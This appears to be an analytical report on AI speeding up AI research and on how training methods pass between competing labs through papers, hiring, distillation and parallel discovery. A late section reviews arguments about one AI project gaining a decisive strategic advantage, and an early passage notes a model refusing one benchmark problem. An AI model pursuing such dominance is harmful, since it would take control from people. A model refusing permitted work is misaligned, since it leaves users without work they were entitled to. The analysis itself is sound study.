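AI systems can already do some parts of research very well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model gets a research problem, a score to improve and 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. In a sample problem, it has to select 500 million tokens of text from a pool ten times larger, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them reaches the lowest possible loss. The tested model describes the experiments, and a separate AI system writes the code and runs them, so the test depends less on programming skill.

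Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, with at least two attempting each of the eight problems. The best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the problems, so its result covers seven.

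The compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months throughout. These trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows as a run goes on, so a model that is only slightly better can match an expert's final score much sooner.

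None of the AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and a few modified them. The experts' submissions contained nothing new by this standard either, so the experiment doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may just be too little for a major discovery.

The problems are also better defined than most research problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the compute efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. TasteVal leaves out very large experiments and the choice of which problems to work on. Anthropic has tested a related skill, judging research proposals, with 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety experiments. Models did worse than human researchers, but answers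 were marked against experts' preferences rather than the results of experiments.

### What TasteVal would mean for acceleration

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research judgement can speed up progress by itself. The share of simulations in which this produces accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as fast, and that results on one chip carry over to frontier research. It also uses the compute measure, which has accelerated, rather than the final scores, which haven't.

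They also added their results to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI ran all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions they considered. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, and most of a lab's research compute probably goes to experiments. Progress would not yet sustain itself with that budget.

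AI's record on real training code is more modest. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to improve a NanoGPT record by 2%, and Whitfill and Wu report that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent cut a language model's training time by 1%. Jaffe and Sherburn cite work by METR suggesting that agents are nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on such optimization tasks. People can pay for thousands of attempts when each is cheap, but that is much harder when each is a large training run.

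Gains of this kind may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI could therefore briefly speed up progress in the parts of research that are easiest to check, after which progress would slow as the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

### Measurements from inside the labs

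AI is doing a lot of research work under human direction, according to labs' own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's supply of compute had also grown. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

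The effect on researchers' productivity is less clear. In a METR (2026) note, Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic would raise its researchers' productivity. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8×. Other assumptions give 2.3× to 2.9×. These figures could be too high if AI writes longer or less useful code than people do, and Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

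In a separate METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2× as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3× a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR also looked into why the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributes about 80% of the increase to AI and has ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. By that estimate, AI would have made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. The gain came mostly from AI helping human researchers, since it could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

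To test whether r is above 1, a lab would have to hold its chips and human staff constant and see whether each improvement in its models made the next one arrive sooner. A one-time doubling of the pace doesn't show this. Labs could provide weaker but useful evidence by publishing how fast their training efficiency improves and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI researchers.

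### When AI might take over the research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI system able to develop its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though its opening summary gives no date.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics is an imperfect comparison, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking a new training method may take a very large experiment.

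Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are about different milestones, so they conflict less than the dates suggest. AI could match the best researchers in 2028, as Patel expects, and still not cause an explosion if experiments remained scarce or r was below 1.

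## How a discovery reaches competing labs

A better training method, whether a person or an AI system found it, gives a lab a lead only while its rivals lack it. Rivals can read about the method in a paper, study an openly released model, hire someone who worked on the method, or piece it together from hints. They may also discover it independently, or skip it and train on text generated by the model it produced. Some of these routes take days and others most of a year, and all of them leave rivals with more work to do.

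Published methods mostly don't change which lab is ahead. Suppose two labs each have 10^26 FLOP for a training run, and a university publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Both labs adopt it, so each now has 2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. If one lab also has an unpublished recipe with a gain of 3, its effective compute is three times its rival's. At 9 to 13 index points per tenfold gain in effective compute, that is a lead of 4 to 6 points, or roughly four or five months of recent progress.

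Publication can even favour the lab with more chips. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so a lab that has enough chips for those runs gains more from the same published method.

### What the frontier labs publish and what they keep

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the shift to secrecy began with GPT-3, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights (the trained parameters) and training procedures private. Some people in the field defended this on safety grounds, while others pointed out that it began just as the models became commercially valuable.

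Google DeepMind later tightened its own publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that the company introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that researchers learn early under the rules what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz.

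Both accounts can be true, since a count of papers doesn't show which ones are missing. A six-month embargo also matters, because if software improves by 3× to 10× a year, the frontier advances 1.7× to 3.2× before rivals can read the paper.

Conference records are loosely consistent with this. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024. Later industry papers documented their methods better than earlier ones, perhaps because they were essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the papers that disappeared were probably the commercially useful ones. But the share could also have fallen because universities submitted more papers.

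METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives the best recent view of what a lab withholds. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its researchers could see, including historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, data efficiency, and how well Anthropic used its chips. Outside estimates of software progress lack these data. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

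Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision by saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The statement was reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That makes the missing evidence hard to replace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions complaining that the public report "is missing too much".

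McCandlish's explanation is some evidence that Anthropic has methods its rivals lack, but it doesn't show how many. A company can't know exactly what its competitors have worked out, so it will also hide some methods they already have.

Labs can also keep models private. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026.

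### Why outsiders can't measure the secret part

Outsiders can't tell from a released model's scores and estimated training compute how much of its performance comes from a secret algorithm rather than from better data, post-training or training on a rival's outputs. If another lab matches the model, that lab may have learned the same method or used a different one.

The known cases also make leaks look more certain than they are, because they can't include methods that a lab has kept secret. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead, other labs identify and reverse-engineer the key advances, and the gap closes. It concludes that "nothing stays secret forever". But matching scores show only that the lab lost its advantage, not that its rivals learned the method.

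### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) disclose far more, releasing the weights of many models with technical reports on how they built them. DeepSeek has described MLA, its compact form of attention, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. Barnett could list the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek had written them up, but no outsider could do the same for a current Claude or GPT model.

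A rival can read such a report the day it appears and learn which components to try. It still has to collect its own training text, because most open models come with only the final weights and not the data or source code behind them, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes. It must also get the components to work in its own code, which often failed in the Tencent experiment. Then it needs a new training run, which Ho supposes takes three months, during which the leader keeps making progress.

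People at Chinese labs apparently see a lot of value in waiting for DeepSeek's releases. AI Proem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, reports conversations in Beijing in which one person said that months of in-house experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next open release. Others claimed that Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 are built on DeepSeek's designs.

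AI Proem presents these claims as unverified. Moonshot may have borrowed a design, but the public documents point to a lot of independent work. Its report on Kimi K2 describes generating large amounts of synthetic data for tool-use tasks, followed by reinforcement learning. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained its own earlier base model further on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

Openness is also a business decision that companies can reverse. After DeepSeek released R1, several Chinese labs began releasing their models openly too, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed models and opened ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed. Open releases don't reliably narrow the gap with the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's reports as easily as Zhipu can.

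### People and suppliers

A researcher who changes jobs can bring knowledge that reports usually leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and which settings mattered. This can spare the new employer months of failed experiments. But the employer still needs its own code, data and chips, and one person rarely knows a large lab's whole training method.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that staff turnover is high enough that breakthroughs rarely stay within one institution or country. It notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had undergraduate degrees from China. That figure shows how international the field is, but it doesn't measure how fast training methods move between companies.

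Ho thinks the movement of researchers between labs doesn't clearly favour the labs that are behind. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but many others move from universities and smaller labs to the richest ones. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

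Companies can also delay employees' moves to competitors. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some DeepMind staff have contracts that keep them from joining a competitor for up to a year after they leave, in some cases on full pay. At the recent pace of progress, much of what they know about the frontier will be out of date by the time they start work, though their general research judgement will stay useful for longer.

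Labs share suppliers as well as staff. AI Proem repeatedly heard off the record that a frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled data with one or two months of exclusivity. The seller could then offer part of the set to Chinese labs for $1 million to $2 million. If these accounts are right, rivals could buy that data once the exclusivity period ended, without having to discover or steal anything. They would still need working reinforcement learning systems to get the most from it. No vendor or lab has confirmed the practice on the record, so these accounts are weak evidence.

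### How rivals reproduced o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Rivals had some warning. Cloutier and colleagues point to an OpenAI paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and to OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. They add that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering.

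When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing, and that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which denied competitors the most useful text to train on. Other labs therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but they had to develop a working version themselves.

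DeepSeek quickly followed OpenAI's o1-preview with its own reasoning model, R1, released four months later in January 2025. On the composite of reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues use, in which the best model of the period scores 100, R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, about eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Better-funded labs may have been much faster. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of the announcement, and finds this plausible. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so a lab can learn a method well before it releases a model that uses it.

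Counting a rival's lag from the leader's announcement can understate the leader's head start, because it leaves out the months in which rivals didn't know there was anything to copy. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it. GPT-4, for comparison, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

R1 also appears to have taken much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little, so its o1 estimate is mainly a guess about the pre-training of GPT-4o. Most of the apparent tenfold difference therefore comes from the base models, where DeepSeek had an efficient mixture-of-experts design, and doesn't show that copying reasoning takes a tenth as much compute as inventing it. The estimates also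 leave out failed experiments, where an inventor would be expected to use the most compute.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it was trained, so a lab that wanted a reasoning model in February 2025 could start from a published method instead of hints. OpenAI's secrecy had kept the method from other labs only until one capable rival, which published more openly, worked out its own version.

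### AlphaFold 2, rebuilt from an outline

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team working from hints had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching it.

At first the RoseTTAFold team had only an outline of DeepMind's method. It knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a final component whose predictions rotated along with the molecule, but it didn't know the exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

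RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% on a measure of how closely their predicted shapes for the contest's proteins matched the real ones. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute, 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21, so part of the difference may be due to scale. Ho still guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. RoseTTAFold's developers reproduced most of the result in seven months from an outline of the method, and the unpublished details probably explain a good part of the remaining gap.

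Both cases involve what Ho calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success persuades others that the effort is worthwhile. Knowing that something is possible spares a follower the riskiest part of research, deciding what to pursue, but the follower still has to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs with strong incentives to copy what they can, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

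This evidence is also biased toward discoveries that spread. People write about o1 and AlphaFold 2 because others reproduced them, and both were striking results that their developers announced. Labs don't announce a change to pre-training that makes a model 1.3 times as efficient, so competitors may never know to look for it.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation lets a follower gain abilities without learning how the leader produced them. The follower sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In the original, stricter sense, distillation trains a model on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, but companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal those probabilities in full.

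DeepSeek tested how well this works by distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is the graduate-level science test.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
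| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME and 87% as high on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored only 36% and 47% as high, though it still did well on the easier MATH problems. Because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, the students are smaller relative to it than they appear in the table.

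The amount of data is tiny compared with pre-training. Alibaba had trained the biggest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as much. A follower still has to do the pre-training alone or use someone else's open release, because a few billion tokens can teach a model to reason only if it is already capable.

The amount of compute that distillation saves is harder to estimate. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models improved their GPQA Diamond scores as much as several times more pre-training compute would have, and their MATH scores as much as orders of magnitude more. These results differ so much that it is risky to rely on either, so Epoch AI also looked for cases in which the distilled model kept a broad set of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini"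 models may have several times fewer parameters than their full-size counterparts, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

One of these comparisons is in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Ho thinks distillation can probably cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but weakly doubts that it cuts it tenfold.

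Student models also tend to do well on benchmarks that resemble their training and worse on tasks that require a lot of stored knowledge. Copying answers improves reasoning only to a limited extent, because a model generally has to learn from its own attempts, which requires a follower to have its own reinforcement learning systems. The leader can also keep its best model private. Nobody outside Anthropic could train on the outputs of the three models that METR identified.

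Distillation has become a subject of political dispute. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

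In a memo on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models. Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the memo in *Crossed Wires*, his Daily Maverick column, and points out that the office also conceded that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals. Sidley calls distillation a kind of apprenticeship and argues that American companies routinely do it to one another, but gives no source for his main example.

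Neither accusation shows how much the copied text helped. One independent comparison of the words and phrases that different models overuse suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Companies that sell access to their models can see in their logs who requested what, but only the accused firms know what they trained on and how their models would have scored without the copied text.

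### When two labs find the same thing

A lab can also lose its lead to a rival that hasn't copied its work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly reached the same results in mathematics and computer science at almost the same time.

The closest match concerns the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, and Anthropic announced a nearly identical one a few hours later. Both companies said their models had found it on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis and assessed the proof for OpenAI, called the coincidence of dates a complete shock.

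On 23 November the two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic about six hours before the other. The conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since 1979. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs differ in approach, which makes it unlikely that one lab copied the other's argument.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries came days or months apart.

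Two labs with similar models and budgets and the same literature will probably often solve the same problems at about the same time. But the timing of announcements exaggerates this, because a company that has been polishing a result will publish at once when its rival does. Two results released six hours apart may have been discovered much further apart.

The attempts weren't always independent, either. OpenAI began its work on a Millennium Prize problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A rival can learn from such a rumour where to direct its agents, even if it learns none of the mathematics. Something similar could explain why both labs succeeded on the same day in October. If each lab had been equally likely to succeed on any day in a two-month window, the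 chance of both succeeding on the same day would have been about 1 in 60.

Simultaneous discovery is probably less common for training methods than for these problems. The exponential time hypothesis was a precise public question, and both labs knew what an answer would look like. Nobody has stated the next improvement to pre-training as a problem to solve. Checking a new training method also costs far more than checking a proof, and the result can depend on the rest of a lab's training recipe. Two labs could have the same idea in the same week, and one might drop it after an unlucky test.

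Labs also publish their theorems but hide their training methods, so there is no public record from which to count simultaneous discoveries in training. Even when a lab publishes a theorem, rivals gain little of the ability that produced it. Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the exponential time hypothesis with Impagliazzo, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that releasing a proof doesn't give anyone equal access to the tools behind it.

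Labs seem most likely to converge on the general direction of research. Before o1 appeared, every major lab was already working on longer reasoning, and several would probably have built a reasoning model within a year or so even if OpenAI had said nothing. There is much less reason to expect them to converge on the many small choices that make such a model efficient. Comparing dated experiment logs from two frontier labs would show how often both had found the same method before either could have heard about it from the other. If this were common, secrecy would protect a lead for less time than the labs' behaviour suggests they expect.

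## Whether a rival's breakthrough is what costs a leader its position

Copying keeps rivals close behind a leading lab but can't put them ahead of it. This suggests that a leader that keeps improving at its usual pace will keep its lead unless a rival discovers something that the trend gave no reason to expect.

Part of the claim is true by definition. If two labs improve at the same steady rate, the one in front stays in front, so the order changes only when somebody departs from the trend. A rival's discovery is just one way for that to happen. The leader's advantage in effective compute is

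(C₁ / C₂) × (S₁ / S₂)

where C₁ and S₁ are the leader's training compute and accumulated software gains, and C₂ and S₂ are the rival's. The rival takes the lead when the product falls below 1. A breakthrough raises S₂, but so does better training data, and the rival can raise C₂ by getting more chips. The leader can also slip on its own, by backing the wrong research or botching a large training run. What needs testing is whether breakthroughs are the usual cause.

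### Two older arguments about leads

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could get far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself until it was far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes him as expecting this to take weeks or hours rather than years.

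*Engelbart as UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008) gives a historical counterexample. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in so general a technology, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Hanson added that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, so improving any one would add little to the whole.

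Hanson also listed conditions that affect how equal competitors' results are. Gaps grow when resources are unequal, when one win helps with the next, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and they shrink when information leaks and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected improvements to stay with the project that made them, because AI programs of the time had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learned.

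On that point Hanson has been closer to right so far. The frontier labs all build on the Transformer and read the same papers, and a lab that is behind can train on a rival's outputs. But the debate was mainly about AI that improves itself without human help. No lab is known to have built that, so the evidence from recent years doesn't settle the debate.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a lead becomes a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the relevant chapter, a lead of months could be enough. This depends on how long the leading AI takes to gain power compared with how far behind the next project is, a comparison that *The polarity problem* sets out in general form. A rival three months behind arrives too late if the leading AI becomes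 vastly superior in a week, but the same gap hardly matters if that takes 20 years.

In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group hosted by Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the view that gradual progress would keep any one project from dominating. He argues that gradual progress can still be fast, and that a few months' lead is worth more the faster the field moves.

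### What a four-month lead is worth

As an illustration with round numbers rather than published estimates, suppose effective compute at today's frontier labs grows 40-fold a year. In four months it grows by a factor of 40^(4/12), or about 3.4, so a lab that is four months ahead has about 3.4 times its rival's effective compute.

If the rival alone has a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, its effective compute becomes 10/3.4, or about 2.9, times the leader's. When effective compute grows 40-fold a year, a 2.9-fold increase takes about 3.5 months, so the rival is about 3.5 months ahead.

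The rival stays ahead until the leader has the method too. Reproducing only a 2.9× gain would bring the leader level, and reproducing the full 10× would restore its four-month lead. If the leader hears of the method only when the rival releases a model, then needs a month to get a working version and three months for a new training run, the rival's public lead would last about four months. That lead could be much shorter if the leader had heard rumours and started early.

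The same discovery equals more months of progress when progress is slower. At 40-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals 7.5 months of progress. At 12-fold a year, the low end of the range for recent frontier growth, it equals 11 months. The table shows where the rival would stand after a tenfold discovery that the leader hasn't copied.

| Growth in effective compute | Leader's original lead | What the lead is worth | Rival after the discovery |
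|---|---|---|---|
| 40× a year | 4 months | 3.4× | 3.5 months ahead |
| 40× a year | 7 months | 8.6× | 0.5 months ahead |
| 40× a year | 14 months | 74× | 6.5 months behind |
| 12× a year | 4 months | 2.3× | 7 months ahead |
| 12× a year | 7 months | 4.3× | 4 months ahead |
| 12× a year | 14 months | 18× | 3 months behind |

A rival's compute disadvantage can offset the gain from a discovery. If the rival has equally good software but a tenth of the leader's compute, a tenfold gain in software efficiency only brings it level. If the leader's compute then grows fourfold a year while the rival's only doubles, the rival falls behind by another factor of two each year.

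A rival may not need a breakthrough to overtake the leader. Seven improvements of 1.2× that the leader lacks multiply to 3.6×, which is enough to overturn a four-month lead even at the faster growth rate. A leader that makes no progress for four months also loses a four-month lead to a competitor that only keeps pace with the trend.

A secret tenfold gain is also a lot to assume. Reasoning models are the only recent advance that clearly brought a gain of about that size on broad tests, and OpenAI announced them as soon as it had a model to release.

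### How far behind the followers are

Using its capabilities index (ECI), Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This was slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

The test was lenient because an open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled sets of benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The lag is therefore probably closer to six or seven months than to four.

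Chinese models have been 7 months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI analysis. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in the period Epoch AI studied came from the United States.

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the lag between closed and open models is shrinking quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open model took to match the closed model that began each era. That time roughly halved from one era to the next. Llama 3.1 405B took about 17 months to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

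Three cases are weak evidence for a law, especially when the authors chose the eras with hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The halving also describes how fast followers reach an old target, and the leader has improved by then. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a score of 158. Epoch AI's measure tracks the moving frontier and shows no sign of the lag halving.

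Estimates of how far newer Chinese models trail the American frontier depend heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score.

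Those figures measure how long ago American models first performed as well as K3 does now. scaling01 extended the trends of individual labs to forecast a future lag, and expected Moonshot or Zhipu to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 8.8 months after its April launch. This lag is longer because Mythos was unusually far ahead. The forecast assumes that both Chinese labs stay on their recent trends.

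Other estimates from 2026 vary just as much. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the US standards agency NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models trailing by just 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year.

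The 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Percentage gaps like this shrink as models approach full marks. If the scores are roughly the share of tasks a model gets right, DeepSeek's model makes about 14% more mistakes. The 3% doesn't measure how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

All these lags are measured from release dates, so they leave out any time a model spends inside the lab before that. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes. Selected partners got it on 7 April, and the related Claude Fable 5 reached the public on 9 June, more than three months after the internal release. If Chinese labs release their models sooner after training, the real lag is longer than these figures. Labs could correct them by publishing the date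 each model first reached its final score.

### How labs have actually lost the lead

OpenAI had a large lead after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, although Google had invented the Transformer. By late 2025 Google had caught up. In November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 to 4 ECI points higher than OpenAI's best model, equivalent to about three months of progress. OpenAI matched it 23 days later with GPT-5.2.

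Jerry Tworek, who had just left his post as OpenAI's vice president of research, said in January 2026 that Google began to take large language models seriously after ChatGPT and that OpenAI then fumbled its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Former OpenAI research head says Google caught up after ChatGPT momentum faded*. He thought a company with OpenAI's advantages should always stay ahead, but he didn't say what its biggest mistake had been.

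Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, so he knew its research well but may have had reasons to criticise its choices. But OpenAI's long struggle to scale up pre-training supports his view. Google had chips, data and researchers from the start and needed to put them to work. Management and compute seem to explain its recovery better than any known discovery does, although Google could have made one without publishing it.

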